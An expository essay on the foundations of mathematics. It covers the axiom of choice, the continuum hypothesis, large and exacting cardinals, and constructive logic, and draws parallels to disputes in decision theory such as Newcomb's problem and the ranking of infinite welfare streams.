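Martin-Löf thinks that the axiom of choice won acceptance mainly because branches of mathematics such as topology, algebra and functional analysis needed it early in their development. Algebraists, for example, use it to prove that every vector space has a basis, a set of vectors from which one can build every other vector in exactly one way. They usually apply it in an equivalent form called Zorn's lemma, and it entered the standard curriculum in that form towards the end of the 1930s.

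AC also had unwelcome results. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Tarski used it to prove that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them, by rotating and moving them, into two balls of the original size. Mumford and Friedman (2026) explain in *A Foundation for the Core Mathematician* that certain combinations of two rotations carry each point of a sphere to infinitely many others, which sorts all the points into families. AC picks one point from every family, and the pieces are built up from these points. The pieces are so scattered that no volume can be assigned to them, so the volumes need not add up. Most mathematicians took the theorem to show that not every set has a volume, though one could instead treat it as a refutation of AC.

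Another worry was that AC might introduce a contradiction. Between 1935 and 1938, Kurt Gödel proved that it cannot if the other standard axioms are free of contradiction. He described a universe of sets that grows in stages, where each stage adds only sets that can be defined from earlier ones. All the other standard axioms hold in this universe. AC holds as well, because one can put the definitions in order and pick from each set the member whose definition comes first.

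The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this relative consistency proof with finally ending doubts about AC's soundness. But if Martin-Löf is right about when the axiom became established, the proof can't be the main reason mathematicians accepted it. The proof also gave no reason to think that AC is *true*. Baire had granted in 1905 that the idea behind the axiom was not contradictory, and still rejected it.

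In 1922, Abraham Fraenkel showed that AC can't be proved from the other axioms in a slightly different system, which contains "atoms", objects with no members and nothing to tell them apart. He arranged infinitely many atoms in pairs, like Russell's socks, and kept only the sets that depend on finitely many atoms, so that swapping the two atoms in any pair containing none of those atoms leaves the set unchanged. If one of these sets were a function that picks an atom from every pair, there would be a pair {c, d} that it didn't depend on. Swapping c and d would have to leave the function unchanged, but it would also change the function's pick from that pair to the other atom. This is a contradiction, so none of the remaining sets is such a function.

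In 1963 Paul Cohen proved the same for ordinary sets, using a new method called forcing. AC is therefore independent of the other axioms. In 1970 Robert Solovay built a model in which those axioms and DC hold and every set of real numbers has a measure. He had to assume that a certain large cardinal axiom is consistent, but his model showed that analysts could keep almost everything they use without allowing the non-measurable pieces that Banach and Tarski needed. Few mathematicians gave up AC as a result. By then it had been in the textbooks for thirty years, and algebraists wanted to keep the theorem that every vector space has a basis.

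### Judging an axiom by its consequences

Zermelo's list of theorems was an early case of extrinsic justification, which supports an axiom by its consequences rather than its obviousness. Russell stated the idea generally in 1907, writing that we often believe axioms because we can see that their consequences are true, and that scientists come to believe in laws of nature the same way. Gödel agreed, and later suggested that an axiom that wasn't obvious at all might deserve acceptance if it had enough checkable consequences and gave powerful new methods for solving problems. The philosopher Penelope Maddy made extrinsic justification central to the study of set theory, but dropped the comparison with physics in her later work. On her account, a good axiom effectively helps set theorists achieve their goals.

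Avner Ash and Justin Clarke-Doane object to Russell's comparison in *Intuition and Observation*, using AC as their example. AC implies things that most people find plausible, such as that if two sets differ in size, one is larger than the other. It also implies the Banach-Tarski theorem. Someone who weighs these consequences could keep AC, keep only DC or adopt an axiom that contradicts AC. Physicists who argue over dark matter, by contrast, agree on the observations that a theory has to explain. Colour-blind scientists also agree that they are colour-blind, whereas mathematicians with unusual intuitions about sets seldom regard them as a defect.

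A single person's intuitions can also be inconsistent. Schechter remarks that AC agrees with most mathematicians' intuition and that the well-ordering principle goes against it, although the two are equivalent.

Ash and Clarke-Doane also quote the set theorist Donald Martin, who thinks that individual mathematicians often accept an axiom just because they know it is standard. If so, the popularity of AC is poor evidence of its truth. Their objection is weaker against Maddy's account, which requires mathematicians to agree about aims, not intuitions. Mathematicians in the 1930s disagreed widely about what a set is, but most of them wanted general theorems in algebra and topology, which AC allowed them to prove.

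### What acceptance left open

David Mumford and Sy-David Friedman acknowledge that most research mathematicians are content with ZFC, but propose keeping only DC and replacing the rest of AC with an axiom that Christopher Freiling based on throwing darts. Two people independently throw one dart each at the line from 0 to 1. Beforehand, someone has assigned to every point on the line a set so small that a random dart has no chance of hitting it. It seems that neither dart should land in the set assigned to the point the other hit. Freiling's axiom is that, for every such assignment, there are two points, neither of which lies in the other's set. A stronger version, with infinitely many darts, contradicts AC.

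They also describe a trick that AC makes possible. You put a real number of your choice in each of infinitely many boxes. A magician opens all but one of them and predicts the number in the last, with a chance of success as close to certainty as you like. To be right 99% of the time, the magician divides the boxes into 100 infinite rows. Call two rows related if they are the same from some point on. AC picks a representative from every family of related rows, and the magician memorizes these representatives. The magician then:

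1. picks one row at random and opens all the others;
2. notes the last place at which any of the opened rows differs from its representative;
3. goes to the next place along in the unopened row, and opens every box in that row except the one there;
4. recognizes the row's family from its later boxes, and predicts that the closed box matches the representative.

This fails only if the chosen row keeps differing from its representative for longer than every other row does, and at most one of the 100 rows can do that. No human magician could learn the representatives, because nobody can describe them.

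The best-known rival to AC is the axiom of determinacy. It concerns games in which two players take turns naming whole numbers forever, producing an infinite sequence. A set of sequences, fixed in advance, counts as wins for the first player, and all other sequences are wins for the second. According to the axiom, one of the players has a winning strategy whatever this set is. AC implies that this is false. With AC, one can well-order all possible strategies and go through them, each time picking an unused sequence that could arise when a player uses that strategy and making it a loss for that player. There is always such a sequence, because each strategy is compatible with more sequences than one has used so far. In the resulting game, neither player has a winning strategy.

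Determinacy also has attractive consequences, including that every set of real numbers has a measure. Mumford and Friedman report that some set theorists adopt it and others reject it. Many avoid having to choose by assuming AC for the whole universe of sets and studying determinacy inside a smaller universe built from the real numbers, where AC can fail.

### The same test for causal dominance

Two-boxers appeal to causal dominance, the version of the dominance principle that holds fixed everything the agent's act does not cause. One-boxers reject it. The history of the axiom of choice suggests four ways they might be persuaded.

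One-boxers certainly use something like dominance. A one-boxer who finds $10 on the pavement picks it up without working out what this is evidence of. But picking it up is no evidence about anything else that matters, so a weaker principle is enough. It recommends following dominance whenever an act neither affects the relevant circumstances nor is evidence about them. CDT, EDT and FDT agents can all accept this. One-boxers are in the same position as the French analysts, whose own work committed them to DC but not to AC.

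Algebra and topology then gave mathematicians a reason to go beyond DC. It is hard to find a similar reason for one-boxers to accept causal dominance. The best candidate is that it permits smoking in the smoking lesion problem, but FDT already permits this, and Eells argued that EDT does too. The principle's most distinctive result is the advice to take both boxes, which one-boxers consider a reason to reject it. The independence axiom was somewhat more useful. It helped von Neumann and Morgenstern derive a scale of utility from preferences, and economists built much of their theory of risk on that result, whatever they thought of the axiom itself.

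Consistency proofs are even less useful for settling decision theory. Hardly anyone suspects that causal dominance is contradictory, and Joyce's theorem already provides a common framework for CDT and EDT. Gödel's consistency proof reassured mathematicians because a contradiction was the worst thing they had to fear from AC. One-boxers object that following causal dominance would lose them $1,000,000, and a proof that the principle is consistent would not answer that objection.

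Marking a theorem's assumptions works well in print. A game theorist can write "assuming that the players follow CDT" above a theorem, and a reader who prefers EDT can still check the proof and learn from it. Sierpiński's readers could likewise note which results used AC without deciding whether to accept it, because nobody had to act on it. But an agent in Newcomb's problem has to take one box or both, and stating which decision theory she assumes doesn't let her avoid that choice.

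### Ranking infinite futures

AC also has a direct bearing on one problem about rational choice. Suppose that a planner wants to compare policies whose effects last forever. Each policy leads to an infinite stream of welfare, with a number between 0 and 1 for every generation. The planner would like a ranking of all streams that meets three conditions:

- **Completeness.** Of any two streams, one is better or they are equally good, and these comparisons are transitive.
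- **Impartiality.** Swapping the welfare of any two generations makes a stream neither better nor worse.
- **Pareto.** If every generation is better off in one stream than in another, the first stream is better.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that such rankings exist. He first ranked one stream above another if reordering finitely many of its generations could make it at least as good for every generation and better for some. This leaves many pairs unranked. For example, neither 1, 0, 1, 0, … nor 0, 1, 0, 1, … ranks above the other, because each is better for infinitely many generations and reordering finitely many doesn't change that. Svensson then extended the partial ranking to a complete one using a general theorem whose proof relies on AC.

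Zame proved that this use of AC is unavoidable. Any ranking that meets all three conditions gives rise to a set of real numbers that has no measure. Solovay's model contains no such set and therefore no such ranking, so one cannot prove that a ranking exists from DC and the standard axioms other than AC. With AC, one can prove that a ranking exists, but Zame showed that nobody can write down a definition of one and prove from ZFC that it satisfies the conditions. In a correction with the same title as Zame's paper, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen later found that one of his preliminary theorems was false, but confirmed the results given here.

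Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion for streams that contain only 0s and 1s, using a Pareto condition that also counts an improvement for infinitely many generations. An infinite set of whole numbers divides the future into blocks of generations. One stream has welfare 1 in every other block, and a second has it in the remaining blocks. Lauwers sorts the infinite sets into two classes according to whether the first stream ranks below the second. Removing the smallest number from a set swaps the two streams, except in the first block, and removing numbers in this and other ways can move a set in either class into the other. Every infinite set therefore has infinite subsets in both classes, and proving that such a sorting exists requires more than DC.

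The mathematician Hermann Weyl compared such existence proofs to news of a treasure without its location. Lauwers repeats the comparison and adds that nobody will ever find this treasure. That is slightly too strong, because we can define a suitable ranking if we add the axiom that Gödel's universe contains all sets. But that ranking would settle the hard comparisons by the order in which sets appear in that universe, which has nothing to do with anyone's welfare.

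Lebesgue's demand for a definition is much more reasonable here than it was in 1905, because a planner cannot choose a policy using a ranking that nobody can describe, whereas a mathematician can still prove theorems about such a function. Planners who want a usable rule have to give something up. They can count each generation's welfare for slightly less than the previous generation's, which ranks every pair of streams but favours people who are born early. Or they can prefer a stream whose running total eventually stays ahead by some fixed amount, which treats the generations alike but cannot rank 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, ….

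## The continuum hypothesis and large cardinals

Even with the axiom of choice, ZFC leaves many questions open. The best known is the continuum hypothesis (CH), which Georg Cantor proposed in 1878. Set theorists have known since 1963 that nobody can prove or refute CH from ZFC, and they still disagree about whether it has an answer. But people who disagree about CH agree on nearly everything about whole numbers, and rival decision theories may have a similar common core.

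Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. The whole numbers from 1 upwards pair off with the even ones (1 with 2, 2 with 4 and so on), but Cantor proved that they do not pair off with the real numbers. Given any list of real numbers between 0 and 1, we can construct a new one using only 4s and 5s after the decimal point. Its first decimal digit differs from the first digit of the first number, its second from the second digit of the second number, and so on. The new number is not on the list, so no list contains every real number.

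The continuum hypothesis (CH) is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Set theorists write ℵ₀ for the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ for the next size up and ℵ₂ for the one after that. CH is therefore the claim that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers.

### Why ZFC does not settle CH

Kurt Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute CH if ZFC is consistent. He used the constructible universe, or L, which is the universe of definable sets from his proof about the axiom of choice. Each set in L is defined at some stage by a finite string of symbols that may mention sets from earlier stages, so if there are only countably many sets at one stage, the next stage adds only countably many more. Gödel proved that every real number in L appears at a stage with only countably many stages before it. There are ℵ₁ such stages, each with countably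 many sets, so L contains only ℵ₁ real numbers and CH is true there.

Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove CH either. His method, forcing, enlarges a model of ZFC, much as one can enlarge the rational numbers by adding √2 and everything one can calculate from it. To make CH fail, one adds ℵ₂ new real numbers, each in the form of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s:

1. Start with a model M that has only countably many members when one looks at it from outside. (Some of its sets still count as uncountable inside M, because M lacks the lists that would show otherwise.)
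2. Describe the new sequences by conditions, which are finite pieces of information such as "the third digit of sequence 5 is 1, and the eighth digit of sequence 12 is 0".
3. Consider every demand, definable in M, that one can always meet by adding to a condition. One such demand is that sequences 5 and 12 differ somewhere, which no condition can rule out because it fixes only finitely many digits. M contains only countably many demands, so one can meet them all in turn. The resulting sequences differ from each other and from every sequence in M.
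4. Add these sequences to M, along with every set that one can build from them and the sets already there. Cohen proved that the axioms of ZFC hold in this larger model. His proof relies on the fact that some finite condition guarantees each truth about the larger model, and that one can work out inside M which conditions guarantee what.
5. Check that the new sets don't include a pairing between ℵ₁ and ℵ₂, which would make the two sizes equal. For each value of a new function, one can narrow the possibilities to countably many inside M. A function with ℵ₁ inputs therefore takes at most ℵ₁ × ℵ₀ = ℵ₁ values, too few to cover ℵ₂.

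The larger model has at least ℵ₂ real numbers, so CH is false in it. Set theorists can then use other conditions to add a pairing between the real numbers and ℵ₁, which makes CH true again. They can keep alternating between the two as often as they want.

### The ladder of large cardinals

Gödel hoped that stronger axioms about infinity would settle questions like CH. Large cardinal axioms assert that there are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. *On cover exacting cardinals* (Lücke and Poveda, 2026) describes them as uncountable infinities that resemble ℵ₀ in their structure. For example, one cannot reach ℵ₀ from below by taking all the subsets of a finite set or by combining finitely many finite sets, because the result is always finite. An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that one cannot reach from below in either of these ways.

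Suppose that κ is an inaccessible cardinal. If we build sets in stages, taking all possible subsets at each stage, and stop after κ stages, the result is a model of ZFC, so ZFC is consistent. ZFC plus the axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists therefore proves that ZFC is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so ZFC alone, if consistent, cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists.

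Each further step on the ladder works in much the same way. In *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, the set theorist Joel David Hamkins (2022) gives the example of a Mahlo cardinal. The sets below it form a model of ZFC with unboundedly many inaccessible cardinals, so the existence of a Mahlo cardinal is a strictly stronger assumption. In general, theory A has at least the consistency strength of theory B if one can prove that B is consistent provided that A is.

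Most of the strongest axioms assert that there is a map from the universe of sets into some part of it, such that whatever is true of a set in the whole universe is true of its image in the part. The more closely the part resembles the whole, the stronger the axiom. In 1968 William Reinhardt proposed a map from the universe to itself, but Kenneth Kunen proved that this contradicts the axiom of choice, so any axiom added to ZFC has to assert something weaker.

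Dana Scott showed that even a measurable cardinal, which corresponds to one of the weakest of these maps, cannot exist if every set belongs to L. Adopting "every set belongs to L" as an axiom would settle CH and much else, but most set theorists think the axiom is too restrictive because it excludes so many large cardinals.

In 1967 Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed that the usual large cardinal axioms do not settle CH, contrary to Gödel's hope. They proved that forcing does not destroy a measurable cardinal if the number of conditions is smaller than the cardinal, and the same is true of the other usual large cardinals. Forcing can make CH true or false with far fewer conditions than the size of any of these cardinals. Given a model with a measurable cardinal, there are therefore models that retain it, some with CH true and others with CH false.

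### Is there an answer?

Peter Koellner, a philosopher at Harvard, argues that questions in a large part of mathematics have determinate answers. Cheng (2026) explains in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* that Koellner sorts mathematical statements into levels. Statements about whole numbers are at the lowest level, followed by statements about sets of whole numbers, which one can treat as real numbers. CH is one level higher because it is about sets of real numbers.

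Koellner's best argument concerns the middle level. Woodin cardinals are a fairly strong kind of large cardinal. If there are enough of them, then forcing, the method used to show that CH is undecidable, can't change any statement about real numbers, or even about the smaller universe built from them. The same cardinals imply that the axiom of determinacy holds in this smaller universe, and determinacy implies that there are models containing Woodin cardinals. Koellner thinks such connections between separate lines of research are good evidence for an axiom. There is nothing comparable for CH yet. According to Cheng, Koellner allows that pluralism might be right about CH, but only as a last resort, if mathematicians discover that no theoretical reason could favour one side.

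Hugh Woodin, a set theorist at Harvard, is looking for such reasons, and has changed his mind about whether they support CH. Around 2000 he argued that CH is false. He proved that, if a further conjecture is true, CH fails under any axiom that settles every question about sets of size up to ℵ₁ in a way that forcing cannot undo. Since around 2010 he has instead been trying to find an "ultimate" version of L that keeps most of the original's orderly structure but allows all the usual large cardinals. Mathematicians could then adopt the axiom that every set belongs to this version of L, which would imply CH.

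McDonald (2024), in *Cardinal Characteristics and Computability*, suggests that Woodin may have moved on because the case against CH had come to depend on such a strong conjecture. He also had a new mathematical reason. Each earlier universe of this kind allowed some large cardinals but excluded stronger ones, so there seemed to be no final one. Woodin found that a suitable universe with a supercompact cardinal would automatically allow all the stronger ones.

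This is good evidence that experts respond to reasons when they think about axioms, but poor evidence that their reflection converges. Nobody found a mistake in Woodin's theorems of 2000, but he now thinks a different set of theorems matters more. Someone who had deferred to him would have rejected CH in 2005 and leaned towards accepting it in 2015. He wanted a single well-motivated account of the sets both times, so even a person with stable standards can end up on either side, depending on what has been proved so far. Others aren't convinced by the new axioms. Stevo Todorcevic told Scientific American for *Dispute over Infinity Divides Mathematicians* that they are not self-evident, or at least not yet.

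Hamkins rejects the search for a single universe. In his view there are many universes of sets, each with its own concept of set, and CH is true in some and false in others, like the parallel postulate in different geometries. Mathematicians already know how CH behaves across these universes, and he considers this knowledge the answer. His main argument is that CH cannot have a "dream solution", a new axiom that settles CH and that everyone finds obviously true. Set theorists have worked for decades in universes where CH holds and in universes where it fails, so if a new axiom rules out either kind, they will take that as a sign that it is not obviously true.

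Freiling's axiom about darts is a good test of this argument. According to the axiom, if every point is assigned a negligibly small set, there are two points that lie outside each other's sets. Mumford and Friedman explain why this refutes CH. If CH is true, the points can be ordered so that each has only countably many before it. Each point can then be assigned the set of points before it, which is countable, so a random dart has no chance of hitting it. But of any two points, one comes before the other and so lies in the other's set, contrary to the axiom. As Hamkins would predict, most set theorists concluded that intuitions about darts are unreliable for such badly behaved sets.

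A critic of Hamkins could reply that familiarity with a universe doesn't make it a correct account of the sets. People can also become familiar with models in which ZFC is inconsistent, and few take these seriously as accounts of the whole numbers. Hamkins also has a historical argument. In a 2026 talk, *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, he imagines that the founders of calculus had written down clear axioms for a number system with infinitely small quantities. CH implies that there is essentially only one such system of the natural size, but without CH there may be several. Mathematicians might then have adopted CH early, as something calculus needs, and found it as natural as they now find the axiom of choice.

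The logician Solomon Feferman doubted that CH is a definite problem. CH is about all possible sets of real numbers, and he thought the idea of an "arbitrary" subset of an infinite set was too vague to settle which ones there are. René Baire had a similar worry about the axiom of choice in 1905. Feferman thought the idea could be made precise only by restricting it, for instance to the sets in L, and that it would then no longer be the idea CH was meant to be about. He also proposed a formal test, using a system in which "either A or not A" is assumed only for statements about definite collections such as the whole numbers. He conjectured that the system cannot prove "either CH or not CH", and Michael Rathjen later proved this. The test makes Feferman's view precise, but someone who thinks the sets of real numbers are definite has no reason to accept it.

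Feferman's opponents could claim to grasp infinity more clearly than he did. Abraham Robinson, a logician who held that infinite totalities exist neither in the world nor in any ideal realm, considered this kind of reply in 1964. As Katz, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Formalism 25*, Robinson dismissed the suggestion that someone else's "superior brain" might have a clear conception he lacked, because it left nothing more to debate.

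### Exacting cardinals

Since 2024, set theorists have found a possible obstacle to Woodin's programme. It concerns HOD, the universe of "hereditarily ordinal definable" sets. A set belongs to HOD if it, its members, their members and so on can all be defined by formulas that mention only ordinals (the numbers that count the stages of the universe). Woodin proved that if there is an extendible cardinal (a very large one), then HOD is either very close to the whole universe or very far from it. His HOD Conjecture is that one can prove from this assumption that HOD is close. His programme is based on his Ultimate-L Conjecture, whose weak form implies a weak form of the HOD Conjecture.

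Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke (2024) point out in *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture* that if the HOD Conjecture is true, it is provable, because it asserts only that a certain proof exists. If it is false, a certain theory is consistent, and one can show this only by assuming something stronger, which sceptics may also doubt.

Aguilera and his coauthors introduced exacting cardinals, which, unlike all the traditional large cardinals, cannot exist if every set belongs to HOD. An exacting cardinal is consistent with ZFC if I0, a well-known axiom near the top of the large cardinal hierarchy, is. If ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal above an extendible one, both of Woodin's conjectures are false. The paper derives the consistency of this combination only from large cardinals that contradict the axiom of choice, and many set theorists don't trust those cardinals.

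Bagaria told IFLScience that many people had thought the HOD Conjecture was probably true (*Oops newly discovered infinities might have broken the mathematical universe*). Woodin, who had supervised the doctorates of both Bagaria and Aguilera, was not persuaded by their paper. "I don't buy it at all," he told Quanta (*Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?*, 2025).

Later papers clarified the situation but did not resolve it. *Large cardinals beyond HOD* (Aguilera, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) showed that exacting cardinals lie strictly between two known axioms, I3 and I2, in strength, and that a stronger version, ultraexacting cardinals, has exactly the strength of I0. The order of the exacting and extendible cardinals also matters, because an exacting cardinal *below* an extendible one does not refute the HOD Conjecture.

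Gabriel Goldberg then challenged the inference that two natural axioms are probably consistent together if each is consistent alone. He and Douglas Blue defined a stronger version of exacting cardinals, called "cover exacting" cardinals, and proved that none can exist above an extendible cardinal. Goldberg thinks most of the arguments for exacting cardinals also support cover exacting ones. In November 2026, Lücke and Poveda gave a simpler proof of the same conclusion from a weaker assumption. These results make it harder to assume that an exacting cardinal above an extendible one is consistent, though they don't prove that it is impossible.

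Also in November, *The Contingent HOD Dichotomy* (Hamkins and Yao, 2026) sorted universes by how forcing affects the statement that every set belongs to HOD. In some universes, forcing can switch the statement between true and false, as it can with CH. In others, the statement is false and forcing cannot make it true. The paper treats Woodin's HOD Conjecture as still open.

None of these results settles CH. If the Ultimate-L Conjecture is false, CH will lose the most developed programme supporting it, but that would not show that CH is false.

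### Agreement about whole numbers

People can disagree about CH without disagreeing about whole numbers. Forcing adds new sets to a model but no new whole numbers, so it doesn't change which statements about whole numbers are true. Suppose someone uses CH to prove a theorem about primes. Any model of ZFC can be enlarged by forcing to one in which CH is true. The theorem holds in the enlarged model, and since the whole numbers are the same, it already held in the original one. It therefore holds in every model of ZFC, so it has a proof without CH. The same argument works for a theorem proved by assuming CH is false.

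Large cardinal axioms have new consequences for whole numbers. For example, they prove that ZFC is consistent, and if we code proofs as numbers, this is the statement that no whole number codes a proof of a contradiction from ZFC. But theories on the ladder do not contradict each other about statements of this kind. Suppose a weaker theory proves that every whole number has some property we can check by calculation, and a stronger theory proves the weaker one consistent. If some number lacked the property, a calculation would show it, and the weaker theory would prove a contradiction. The stronger theory rules this out, so it also proves that every whole number has the property.

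Mathematicians can usually compare the strength of the theories they have studied, even when the axioms came from different subjects. Measurable cardinals came from questions about measure, Ramsey cardinals from colouring problems and compact cardinals from infinitary logic. Theories that contradict each other can be comparable too. New Foundations, a set theory that the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937, contradicts ZFC because the axiom of choice is refutable in it. According to a wiki entry that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted in November, GPT-6 Astra found an argument that New Foundations has the same strength as a well-understood variant, and Claude Fable 5.2 turned the argument into a proof in Lean. This puts New Foundations well below ZFC in strength.

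Cheng uses the ladder to argue against pluralism about arithmetic. Let PA be Peano arithmetic and Con(PA) the statement that PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, adding the denial of Con(PA) to it produces no contradiction. But the resulting theory proves its own inconsistency and adds no strength, whereas adding Con(PA) gives a theory higher on the ladder. Cheng considers these decisive reasons to prefer Con(PA).

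The reasons become weaker higher up. The logician Harvey Friedman has found statements about finite combinations of whole numbers that one can prove only with the help of large cardinals. Some of them imply that a "subtle" cardinal is consistent with ZFC, and others imply the same about a huge cardinal, which is far stronger. Cheng therefore thinks that the justification for accepting a statement about whole numbers depends on what one needs to prove it:

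| What the proof needs | Examples | Cheng's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC | The Paris-Harrington principle, a statement about colouring finite sets that PA cannot prove | Decisive reasons to accept the statement |
| A small large cardinal | Inaccessible, Mahlo, subtle | Strong reasons for anyone who accepts these cardinals |
| A medium large cardinal | Measurable, Woodin | Depends on these cardinals, which Koellner thinks mathematical practice strongly supports |
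| A very large cardinal | Supercompact, huge | No decisive reason at present |

Many philosophers think that our conception of the whole numbers is clear enough that every statement about them is either true or false. Cheng replies that, even so, we can't find out whether Friedman's statements are true without relying on disputed axioms about enormous sets. Feferman questioned whether Friedman's examples belong to ordinary mathematics, since Friedman designed them for logical purposes. That makes the problem less pressing for working mathematicians, but the statements are still about whole numbers.

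Hamkins doubts that the ladder shows anything deep. Set theorists invented many large cardinals by strengthening earlier ones, so it is no surprise that these line up. Some comparisons are also still open, such as whether one supercompact cardinal is stronger than two strongly compact ones. Logicians can even construct a sentence for which PA plus the sentence and PA plus its negation have incomparable strength. People usually dismiss such sentences as unnatural because they refer to themselves, but Hamkins replies that self-reference is central to logic and that "natural" often has no clear meaning.

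He also thinks that set theorists suffer from confirmation bias. They compare theories mostly by forcing or by finding a smaller universe inside a given one, and neither method changes which statements about whole numbers are true. But to show that two theories are incomparable, one needs a model in which only the first is consistent and another in which only the second is. Consistency is a statement about whole numbers, so those models must disagree about whole numbers, and the usual methods could never reveal incomparable theories even if there were many.

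Defenders of the large cardinal hierarchy can point to statements from outside the theory of large cardinals that turned out to fit into it. Solovay assumed the consistency of an inaccessible cardinal to build a model in which every set of real numbers has a measure, and Saharon Shelah proved that this assumption is necessary. Hamkins accepts such cases but thinks there are too few to establish a general pattern. Ultraexacting cardinals give him some support. An ultraexacting cardinal alone has the consistency strength of I0, but with a measurable cardinal above it, it implies the consistency of unboundedly many I0 cardinals. Measurable cardinals are so much weaker than I0 that adding one should have made little difference.

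His objections affect how much one can infer from the ladder, but the theorem that CH makes no difference to whole numbers is true whatever set theorists choose to study.

### The shared core of decision theories

CDT and EDT also agree on a large class of cases, and one can prove it. Let *K* stand for the possible states of everything that the agent's act does not cause, and let *u*(*a*, *K*) be the value of doing act *a* in state *K*. The two theories evaluate *a* as follows:

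- CDT: the sum over all *K* of P(*K*) × *u*(*a*, *K*)
- EDT: the sum over all *K* of P(*K* given *a*) × *u*(*a*, *K*)

If no act is evidence about *K*, then P(*K* given *a*) equals P(*K*) and the two sums are the same. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 8 whatever the weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Carrying an umbrella is no evidence about the weather, so both theories value carrying it at 8 and leaving it at 0.7 × 10 = 7. The theories can also recommend the same option when an act is evidence about *K*, if that evidence is too weak to change which option comes out best.

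FDT belongs to this core only if, in addition, nothing in *K* depends on the agent's decision procedure. The case of the blackmailer who demands one dollar shows why. Once the agent knows she is being blackmailed, paying is no evidence about whether the threat has been made, so she pays under both CDT and EDT. Under FDT she refuses, because the blackmailer may have made the threat only after predicting how she would respond.

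The core that decision theories share isn't evidence for any one of them over the others, just as arithmetic isn't evidence for or against CH. Because the theories share this core, people also have good reason to ignore the dispute in most of what they do, as a number theorist can ignore CH.

But the core of decision theory is harder to extend. Set theorists can add a large cardinal axiom and settle more statements about whole numbers, with the same results whether or not they accept CH. Decision theory has no known series of increasingly strong principles that one-boxers and two-boxers would both accept and that would settle more and more of the cases they dispute. Eells's treatment of the smoking lesion is a modest step in that direction. The agent notices her craving before she decides, which brings EDT closer to CDT in that case. In Newcomb's problem, however, her choice usually remains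 evidence about the forecast whatever she notices about herself.

It is also harder to tell whether a question in decision theory belongs to the core. We can tell from a statement's wording whether it is only about whole numbers, but whether a decision belongs to the core depends on what the agent believes about the people who may have predicted her. In Newcomb's problem, a small change in how accurate she thinks the predictor is can move her decision out of the core.

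## Constructive mathematics as a disagreement about logic

People who disagree about the continuum hypothesis still accept the same proofs. In the twentieth century, some mathematicians rejected proofs that almost all their colleagues considered correct, because they objected to the logic. Neither side persuaded the other, but logicians found ways to translate between the two logics, which left them much less to disagree about. A translation between decision theories might similarly reduce the disagreement over Newcomb's problem.

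### What Brouwer and Bishop rejected

The law of excluded middle is the principle that, for every statement P, either P or not P holds. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer rejected it as a general rule. In his philosophy, intuitionism, mathematics is a creation of the mind, and a mathematical object exists only if someone can construct it mentally. To know "A or B", one must therefore have a proof of A or a proof of B. Excluded middle then amounts to the claim that we can settle every mathematical question, and Brouwer saw no reason to believe that. Nobody had proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so he would not assert that it was either true or false.

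Constructivists do not assume the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. As Andrej Bauer explains in *Five Stages of Accepting Constructive Mathematics* (2017), they can still prove that no statement is neither true nor false. They use excluded middle only for statements where they have proved that it holds, such as the statement that two particular whole numbers are equal.

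Brouwer's view, as Hermann Weyl summarized it, was that people learned classical logic from finite collections, whose members can be checked one by one, and then applied it to infinite collections without justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2008), Weyl announced in 1921 that he was joining Brouwer, but he rarely practised intuitionistic mathematics afterwards. Brouwer also applied his standard to his own work. One of the theorems that had made him famous, about points that a continuous function leaves fixed, does not hold under his later principles, which support only an approximate version.

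David Hilbert, the most influential mathematician of the time, replied that taking excluded middle from mathematicians was like forbidding a boxer to use his fists. Bauer thinks the comparison was fair in 1927, when the intuitionists had only a few isolated results, but stopped being fair in 1967, when the American analyst Errett Bishop published a book developing much of modern analysis without excluded middle.

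Bishop complained that much of classical mathematics lacked "numerical meaning", as Crosilla recounts in *Bishop’s Mathematics*. One of his examples was the whole number that is 1 if the Riemann hypothesis is true and 0 if it is not, though any other unsolved problem would work as well. Nobody then knew how to compute this number, even in principle, but classical mathematicians made no systematic distinction between it and a number like 3.

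Bishop also disliked some of Brouwer's mathematics. Brouwer allowed infinite sequences whose terms someone chooses freely, one at a time, and concluded that every function defined on all the real numbers is continuous. A classical mathematician would give as a counterexample the function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others. Bishop did not use such sequences, and every proof in his system is also a classical proof.

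### A proof by cases

A short classical proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. It begins with the law of excluded middle, by which √2^√2 is either rational or irrational.

- If it is rational, let *a* = √2 and *b* = √2. Then *a*^*b* is rational.
- If it is irrational, let *a* = √2^√2 and *b* = √2. Then *a*^*b* = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2, which is rational.

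Either way, suitable numbers exist, but the proof gives two candidate pairs for *a* and *b* without showing which one works. A constructivist considers it incomplete because she requires a proof of "there is an *x*" to supply an *x*.

Bauer thinks it is a poor advertisement for excluded middle, because it is easy to do without. Let *a* = √2 and let *b* be the power to which one must raise 2 to get 9. Then *a*^*b* = √9 = 3. And *b* is irrational, because if it were a fraction *p*/*q*, then 2^*p* would equal 9^*q*, and an even number would equal an odd one. (In fact √2^√2 is irrational, so the second case is the true one, but that is much harder to prove.)

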